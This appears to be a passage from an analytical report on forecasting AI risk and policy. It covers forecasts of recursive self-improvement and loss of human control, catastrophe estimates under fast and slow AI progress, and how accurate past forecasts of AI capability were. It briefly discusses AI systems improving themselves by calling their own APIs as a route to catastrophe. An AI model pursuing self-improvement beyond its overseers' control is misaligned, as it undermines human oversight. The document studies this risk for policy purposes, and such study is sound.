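*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day workshop that tried to forecast policies against a catastrophe in which people lose control of advanced AI. Metaculus ran it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had recently called for a six-month pause in cutting-edge AI development. About 20 experts and professional forecasters took part. They started with four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause in AI development to human extinction, and worked back to the events and policies that might lead to each.

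Workshop participants estimated a 90% chance that systems built from language models would repeatedly make themselves more capable by improving the software around the model, a process called recursive self-improvement. The estimate fell to 67% if the law stopped models from calling themselves through APIs, the interfaces that programs use. It fell to 60% if the United States also banned the open release of models above a certain level of capability. Participants called this ban "export controls".

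The participants' forecasts imply that the API rule without export controls would lower the chance of self-improvement by only about five points, although the rule appears to remove 23 points and export controls another seven. Participants gave the API rule a 7% chance of adoption by 2027 and the two policies together a 5% chance, so export controls would accompany the rule in five out of seven cases. Self-improvement has a 60% chance in those five cases and a 67% chance across all seven, so it must have a chance of about 85% in the other two. Most of the API rule's apparent benefit therefore depends on export controls coming with it.

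Only five or six people answered the average question, so the calculation provides little evidence about the policies. It does show how the condition "if this policy exists" can lead forecasters to assume other policies exist too, even when the organisers mean to ask about only one.

Workshop participants also identified a possible side effect of limiting the computing power that companies could use. They put the chance of more than ten developers at the frontier of AI in 2030 at 51%, or 68% if the government imposed such a limit, because the leaders could no longer pull so far ahead. More developers could mean more intense competition. The group that discussed this thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh the harm, but a funder who looked only at the number of developers might have concluded that the policy was a mistake. A forecast of the final outcome would have to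 include both effects. Someone also still has to estimate how often self-improvement would end in catastrophe.

### Fast and slow AI progress

The longest-range forecasts of this kind concern the speed of AI progress, which is a driver of risk rather than a policy. In May and June 2026, the panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Panellists considered a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's forecasts.

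| Catastrophe before the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

The eight-point difference between the rapid and slow worlds is far larger than the effect of any policy in the nuclear study, but no grant can guarantee slow progress. If a treaty campaign had a 2% chance of turning a rapid world into a slow one, and success removed the whole difference, the campaign's expected effect would be 0.16 points. The effect might be smaller, because a treaty that drove development into secret military projects would produce a different kind of slow world from the one the experts imagined.

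The difference is still useful for choosing which policies to examine. Panellists' main explanation was that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. If that is right, policies that bring adaptation forward could narrow the eight-point difference without slowing AI. In the same survey, the median expert also saw a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. In forecasts that did not assume rapid progress, the expected number of authoritarian states hardly changed.

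On policy, the survey asked about adoption. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting a first release because the models were already public. The forecast would help someone estimate whether a campaign for release restrictions was likely to make a difference, but not what the restrictions would achieve.

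### Missing policies and missing years

These studies largely omit the AI policies that experts rated most highly in the surveys described earlier. None of the panels estimated how much third-party audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protections would change the chance of a catastrophe, or compared them with a grant for safety research. The nuclear study covers one AI policy, the biological study covers two safeguards, and the workshop's best-known figures do not extend beyond self-improvement.

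Panellists' time probably limits this kind of forecasting more than money does. Williams and colleagues paid participants an average of $525 each before prizes, or about $80,000 in all, not counting staff. That is a tiny fraction of the $500 million grants they asked about. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys, and about a third of participants still gave at least one answer that the organisers dropped because it contradicted their other forecasts or their written reasons. A panel on AI could probably forecast the effects of about ten policies before its answers got much worse.

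Most of the forecasts also cover short periods. The biological study covers a single year, so a funder has to guess how long the safeguards would last. If the annual risk stayed at 1.25% without them and 0.4% with them, ten years of protection would cut the ten-year risk from 11.8% to 3.9%, or by about eight points. If an equally capable open model made the safeguards useless after two years, the cut would be only 1.5 points. Experts who agree about the effect in 2028 could therefore disagree fivefold about the policy's value. The nuclear study extends to 2045, but an expert who expected leaders to stop using the network after five years had to account for both its effect and how long it would be used in a single estimate.

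The survey on fast and slow progress comes nearest to measuring whether panellists expect effects to last, because it collected forecasts for three dates. Between 2050 and 2100, the median forecast rises by one point if progress is slow and by five if it is rapid. The median expert seems to think that the speed of AI progress before 2030 will still affect the risk in the second half of the century. Organisers could ask about an audit law or a treaty at the same three dates to find out whether panellists expect its effect to grow or fade.

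## How past forecasts of AI have turned out

Many of the same panels' forecasts of how fast AI would advance can already be checked against what happened, unlike forecasts of a policy's long-run effects. Funders need this record because a safeguard's value depends on how capable AI will be when the safeguard is ready. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but their forecasts of its effects on the wider economy were much more accurate.

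### The 2022 tournament three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament had resolved. The table shows four results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, with the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved. MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

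| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these are the chances of a result at least as good as the real one, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many questions. On four unrelated questions, such a forecaster would by luck average as low as the experts about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters about 0.1% of the time. But these questions were closely related, because the same progress in language models drove all four results. The results are closer to one big surprise than to four, so they are weaker evidence for the experts than the table suggests.

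The experts' lead disappeared across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be climate technology, where both experts and superforecasters were too optimistic, experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but were more accurate only on AI. Perhaps experts tend to be optimistic about their own field, and in AI that optimism happened to be closer to the truth.

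Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Participants still forecast far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

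Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend. A median cancels errors in opposite directions, but it can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, which is why the medians for the Olympiad were so low.

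### What the 2025 panel expected

LEAP, the monthly panel that started in 2025, has asked about newer and harder tests. Most of its questions run to 2030 or later, but AI has already exceeded several of the forecasts.

| Question | When asked | Typical forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
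| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of US work done with generative AI | 2025 | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | Two solutions announced in 2026, not yet accepted under the prize rules |

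The forecast for FrontierMath, a test run by Epoch AI, was the most clearly wrong. Only 23% of the experts surveyed by Murphy and colleagues expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports the 2026 result and compares the panel's forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so his own forecasts are among those compared. Between the forecasts and the 2026 result, the test changed. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Correct answers to faulty problems may have lost marks before the update, so earlier and later scores are not strictly comparable.

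AI reached the experts' 2030 forecast for the programming test almost immediately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps for a different set of problems. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers.

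The third row measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI system could handle tasks of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that the figure rose to 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, when METR, the organisation behind the measure, added a new Anthropic model. That nearly matched the forecast for December before the survey had closed. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year and in October thought this was on track.

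The miss on AI use at work is partly the organisers' fault. They told panellists that AI assisted 2% of working hours, but the economists who produced that figure later revised their estimate, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1% for November 2024. Someone who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 thought AI use would double in about a year. If the figures are comparable, it actually grew by 39%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. The panel's forecast was too low for the level of AI use but too high for its growth. (The 4.1% is the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, so the true growth could be quite different.)

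### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous unsolved problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

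On 8 September 2026, less than a year after that survey closed, OpenAI said that its agents had solved one of the problems, the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), and the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed. Software has checked every step.

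Even so, the panel's question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Neither of the 2026 results can meet the two-year rule before late 2028. The 2030 question remains open, but the process took more than seven years for the one earlier solution. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the Institute has also said a computer's check is not enough and mathematicians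 must understand the proof.

Under these rules, someone who misjudged AI can therefore score better than someone who judged it correctly. Suppose one forecaster foresaw both results and gave a 90% chance for 2027, while another thought AI was hopeless at mathematics and gave 2%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.81 and 0.0004. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run LEAP, also gave 2% for 2027, but because he had read about the two-year wait. His score for 2027 will be the same as the pessimist's, even though he gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040.

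A low forecast for 2027 or 2030 might thus reflect a careful reading of the rules. That would not explain a low forecast for 2040, because a solution found by 2033 could be accepted by then even after a seven-year delay. Yet the median expert saw a 40% chance that no AI solution would qualify by 2040, and a quarter of experts put that chance at about 70% or more.

Panellists had two conflicting statements to weigh about how soon AI might help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one and might need a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI announced its solution to that problem about two months after the year and a half had passed. One expert on the panel instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who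 said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about such problems.

AI researchers as a whole did much worse than the panel. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054, some 28 years too late. They were estimating when AI would be able to do it, so the prize's waiting period doesn't explain the error. Respondents to a similar survey in 2023 had expected it to take 27 years, until about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The median date therefore moved later between the two surveys. This is surprising because Sarma and colleagues describe a consistent shift towards earlier dates in surveys about human-level AI.

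### AI company leaders and "AI 2027"

Todd's comparison covers the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that AI experts did better but were still too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months. He also faults his own forecast, which gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, though because of the two-year rule it may turn out to be a good forecast for the wrong reason.

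AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record for prominent optimists. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold came true. It judged that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was wrong about AI writing 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI about agents joining the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk of xAI about AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton about radiologists soon becoming obsolete.

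These verdicts differ partly because the anonymous ledger lists the "loudest" predictions, and partly because it marks each one as a hit or a miss. Under that system, a prediction that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never comes true, whereas Todd treats the first as a small error. His approach is more useful to someone planning a safeguard, because the safeguard will be ready early if dangerous AI arrives a year later than expected, but the plan is useless if it arrives decades sooner. Still, the leaders mostly gave dates without probabilities, so nobody can tell how well calibrated they were.

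The nonprofit AI Futures Project published a far more detailed forecast, "AI 2027", in April 2025. It describes how AI might advance to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, by the end of 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable quantities progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, progress that the scenario expected to take ten months would take about 15. AI scored 74.5% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

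The 65% depends on how the graders averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Either way, the scenario looked better by August 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year in September 2026, well above the $38 billion that the scenario gave its leading company for that month.

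In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. During 2025, they had also moved their forecasts later. On this measure, the scenario was more accurate than the model they built afterwards.

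This is a good record for such a specific forecast, even allowing for the forecasters having graded themselves. But so far it covers only the speed of AI progress. The scenario's account of how very capable AI would affect the world matters much more for choosing interventions, and nobody can grade that part yet.

### Forecasts that were about right or too high

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in some areas but not all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

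| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

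Two forecasts were nearly exact, three were too low and two were too high. These forecasters probably followed AI more closely than most members of other panels, and they were forecasting only a year ahead. Among them, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

Older forecasts also have a mixed record. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges the overall pace they predicted to have been "just right" as of 2023. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power, scientific publishing measures and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

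Most forecasters have been right about the economy so far. Todd writes that he and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. They deserve only modest credit, because the no-change rule would have produced the same forecast. But the result does count against the idea that forecasters underestimate everything to do with AI, even though they have underestimated how fast its capabilities and revenue would grow.

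### Why forecasters underestimated AI

One explanation is that forecasters relied too much on how often similar things had happened before. Many of LEAP's pessimists argued that mathematicians had solved only one Millennium problem in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, then:

chance of another solution within *t* years = 1 − e^(−*t*/25)

From September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' medians were 10%, 20% and 60%. The match for the first two dates may be a coincidence, but the experts' answers for those dates were about what someone would get by counting past human successes and ignoring AI.

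A forecast also depends on which historical record it uses. Mayland pointed out that the seven problems had been open for about a century on average. One solution in roughly 700 problem-years, with six problems left, implies about a 4% chance of another solution by the end of 2030. His final forecast was much higher because he took Hassabis's statement seriously.

The past is still useful for forecasting. The no-change rule did at least as well as the typical participant in the 2022 tournament, and people who expected cheap hydrogen would have been more accurate if they had used it. Past frequencies failed in mathematics because something new had started doing the mathematics. They could fail for catastrophes caused by AI for the same reason, but forecasters cannot confirm that in advance.

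A second explanation is that people treat exponential growth as linear. Todd admits to this error. If a test score doubles every six months, it goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% over two years. A forecaster who saw the first two-point rise and expected the same rise every six months would predict 10%. This probably explains some of the errors on hard tests with very low starting scores. Near the top of a scale, where progress has to slow down, it is easy to make the opposite error. Several people who overestimated SWE-bench Verified had argued that scores usually climb fast once they reach the steep part of the curve.

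Revenue is a better test because it has no ceiling. Many of the forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis expected revenue to multiply each year, often by two or three times, but their forecasts were still far too low. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, partly based on old data, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times. Applied to the right starting figure, that growth would have produced about $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew almost five times that year, faster than the forecasters expected. Todd describes a similar problem in judging how fast AI's abilities would improve. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between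 the old trend and the new one.

The starting figures given to forecasters in the revenue and working-hours questions were both too low, which caused some of the apparent pessimism about AI. Organisers can easily fix these figures.

The record may also look worse than it is because of which questions people talk about. The 2054 date for a mathematical breakthrough is one of many milestones in the researchers' survey, and Todd had good reason to pick a striking one. Timing also biases the record, because AI can surpass a 2030 forecast in 2026, as it did with FrontierMath, but no one can show that such a forecast was too high until 2030. LEAP's experts also expect self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 and AI to use 7% of the country's electricity. If those figures turn out to be far too high, the errors won't show up for years.

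The fairest evidence therefore comes from lists of questions that were fixed in advance and resolved at the same time. Epoch AI's list is fairly balanced apart from revenue. The tournament's 38 questions show large underestimates for AI and large overestimates for climate technology. Selection explains some of the impression that everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress, but it can't explain the 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold, because the organisers wrote that question three years before anyone knew the answer.

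Forecasters have since revised their views slightly. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The average superforecaster's answer rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the average expert's from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts do, so a funder can no longer assume that superforecasters will predict slower progress.

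Forecasting the arrival of dangerous AI wrongly by a few years can change which intervention should rank first. Suppose safety research takes six years to produce usable methods, an audit law takes two years to put into effect, and both begin in 2026. If dangerous AI arrives in 2034, both are ready and the funder can choose the one with the larger effect per dollar, but only the audits are ready if it arrives in 2029. A panel that expects 2034 may therefore rank the research first for sound reasons and still give bad advice. Organisers could guard against this by asking the panel to estimate each intervention's effect under several arrival dates, including some earlier than its median forecast.

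## Whether accuracy over months carries over to decades

Forecasters' scored records on AI cover a few years at most, but a funder choosing between a treaty and an audit law needs forecasts for 2050 or 2100. Tournament organisers pick superforecasters mainly for accuracy over months, and users of Cooke's model weight experts by their answers to questions that resolve almost at once. Both then rely on the same people for much longer forecasts, which assumes that short-range skill predicts long-range skill. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* points out that this assumption is hard to avoid. Someone who makes hundreds of ten-year forecasts today must wait ten years to learn from the results, and may need another ten to discover that the lessons they drew were wrong.

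The answer could affect how a lot of money is spent. If accuracy over months doesn't predict accuracy over decades, short-range records give a funder no reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 to the domain experts' 3%. The funder might instead average the two, which gives about 1.7%. A safeguard that removes a fixed share of the risk would then be more than four times as valuable as under the superforecasters' estimate.

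### The sceptics' case

Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, according to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* The paper looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more and found no study that settled the matter. Many old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and researchers could seldom compare their forecasts with a simple rule such as extending the trend.

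Public forecasting sites don't supply the missing evidence. Of 47,548 forecasts on one such site, PredictionBook, only 1,369 were for more than five years ahead. Their average Brier score was 0.140, better than the 0.162 for forecasts of less than a year, but people probably ask different questions about the distant future, so this hardly shows that it is easier to predict. If 40% of the events in short-range questions happen, but only 10% of those in long-range questions, someone with no skill who always forecasts the average rate for each set will score 0.24 on the first and 0.09 on the second.

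Sceptics also have reason to expect forecasting skill to fade over decades. The state of the world in 2080 depends on a long chain of elections, inventions and accidents, and a small early change can alter everything after it. Skill at predicting the next event may not help with predicting the fiftieth. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* concludes that such forecasts read more like opinion polls. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) support forecasting tournaments but accept part of this argument. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they describe the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

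AI may also be changing the conditions under which people earned their forecasting records. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best AI forecasters succeeded by taking technical trends seriously, but that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly decide how AI turns out. One example is "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of "AI 2027", wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents. He also expected a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, but the surge was smaller than he feared and the split didn't happen. "AI 2027" made a similar mistake in predicting that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, as they still compete independently.

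The evidence for this argument is thin, since it comes from two scenarios that share an author. But the argument matters because a funder of a treaty campaign mostly needs to forecast politics. It counts more against AI specialists with good technical records than against superforecasters, whose records are largely on geopolitics. Still, forecasting whether a president will lose office by June is very different from forecasting how voters will react if AI takes millions of jobs.

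### Whether forecasting has earned its funding

Some critics think forecasting has received too much money. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 essay, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold estimates that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The movement's other work has gotten hens out of cages and saved lives from malaria, but the critic sees no comparable list of decisions that forecasts have improved, and suspects that donors keep funding forecasting because it is fun and part of their culture.

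Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, gave his personal view in a reply to the essay. He wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. He thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks, whose benefits are also hard to measure, and that governments and donors spending billions on AI policy should spend a small fraction of that money on better forecasts. He conceded that the impact so far was "far from the dream" he had for it. The head of the Swift Centre, another forecasting organisation, partly agreed with the critic and thought that most of the money had been misdirected to platforms and research.

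Rosenberg's argument about fractions is reasonable. If forecasts guided $5 billion of spending, they would only have to make it 2% more effective to justify spending $100 million on forecasting, but nobody has shown that they improve it that much. His clearest public example is the 2022 tournament, which helped inspire a large funder's call for better AI tests because participants expected AI to master the existing ones within a few years. That forecast was useful, and it supports paying for other forecasts of the next few years, but it doesn't help justify relying on anyone's figure for 2100.

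### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best direct evidence comes from questions that Tetlock asked as a sideline to his early research on political experts. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probability that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether certain borders would change through secession or a dispute with a neighbour. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last 25-year period ended in 2022.

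Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group counted as experts on nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group as experts on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists. Over 25 years, the answer was "yes" to five of the 42 nuclear questions and nine of the 40 border questions.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up, measured how well forecasters separated the countries that changed from those that didn't. The measure is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability of change to a randomly chosen country that changed than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

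| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, experts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear status, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups (approximate) | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Nuclear experts' accuracy barely declined as the forecast horizon lengthened, and their lead over generalists grew. On average, experts gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71–75% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, whereas generalists gave them 51–54%. When experts put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Expertise made no significant difference to forecasts about borders.

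The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the contrast arises because expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone sees them. A country needs particular materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear weapon, but borders change for all kinds of local reasons. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, adds that non-experts overestimate how easy it is to develop a nuclear weapon. Forecasting the effects of AI interventions probably involves both kinds of problem. Predicting whether a safeguard will stop someone from stealing a model resembles the nuclear questions, and predicting whether a treaty will survive three changes of government resembles the border questions.

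These results are encouraging, but Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. A weapons programme takes years, so someone who knew about North Korea's reactors in 1997 already knew a lot about where the programme would be in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they posed easy questions about a placid period of history. AI has moved much faster than the subjects they chose.

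The study also can't clearly show that skill at short-range forecasting carried over to long-range forecasting. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests made a high forecast from 1997 correct at 5, 10 and 25 years, so the scores for different ranges partly count the same success. Only one of the five nuclear "yes" answers came from an event more than ten years after the forecast. That event was North Korea's 2006 test, and it counted for the 1988 group, which had four experts. Otherwise, forecasters earned their nuclear scores beyond ten years by correctly expecting nothing to happen.

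Supporters can point to a skill that ought to work at any range, which is knowing how risk builds up. If the chance of an event is constant at *f* in each five-year period, then:

chance within 25 years = 1 − (1 − *f*)^5

If the risk stays constant, a forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance within five years should give it about 41% within 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts by less than this formula implies, and the nuclear experts came closest to it. Organisers could run this check on an AI panel today, though a panellist who expects the risk from AI to rise or fall sharply would have good reason to depart from the formula.

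In 1997 the group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period | Nuclear experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The experts scored better because no war broke out by 2007. Their average Brier score was 0.01, against 0.06 for the other group (lower is better). A single war by then would have reversed the ranking, giving the experts 0.85 and the other group 0.73. The two groups agreed at 50 and 100 years, so the experts' better record doesn't help anyone choose between long-range forecasts.

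### Short-range accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. It compared participants' accuracy on the 2022 tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If all 169 participants were included, each correlation would have a margin of error of about 0.15. A strong relationship is therefore unlikely, but a weak one could have been missed because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely.

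This weakens the argument that either low or high estimates of AI risk deserve more trust because the people who hold them have forecast better. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) preferred superforecasters' estimates partly because of what it called "scant evidence" about track records. In one comparison, superforecasters gave better ranges than academics for the effects of development programmes several years ahead. That task is closer to judging an intervention than most tournament questions are, but the tournament's own results have since shown the two groups to be equally accurate.

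The correlation does not show that short-range skill fails to carry over. The institute compared short-range accuracy with beliefs about 2100, and nobody knows yet which of those beliefs are accurate. Suppose the true risk is 2%, and answers are spread evenly from 1% to 3% among skilled forecasters and from 0% to 4% among unskilled ones. Both groups average 2%, so the correlation is zero, even though the skilled forecasters are closer to the truth on average. Researchers could look for this pattern by checking whether the most accurate participants agree with one another more than the least accurate do, though such agreement could also come from a shared mistake.

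Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. They suspect that people look harder for evidence on their own side when they don't expect a bad score to embarrass them. A more charitable explanation is that someone who expects the danger to come from far more capable systems in the 2040s had no reason to predict an unusual 2024.

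*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospect of computers with minds, also found that participants' skill at predicting other people's answers was largely unrelated to their own beliefs. The survey tested this skill with only two questions, so it is weak evidence either way.

### Why quiet years cannot separate 0.4% from 3%

Waiting for the outcome wouldn't settle the disagreement over extinction either. With the superforecasters' estimate rounded to 0.4%, humanity's chance of surviving to 2100 is 99.6% under the lower forecast and 97% under the higher one. The ratio is 1.03, so someone who initially considered the two forecasts equally likely to be right should, if humanity survives, end up only 50.7% confident in the lower one.

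More questions would help if they were independent and carried similar risks.

| Number of comparable questions | Chance that no event happens if 0.4% is right | Chance that no event happens if 3% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 97% |
| 10 | 96% | 74% |
| 100 | 67% | 5% |
| 200 | 45% | 0.2% |

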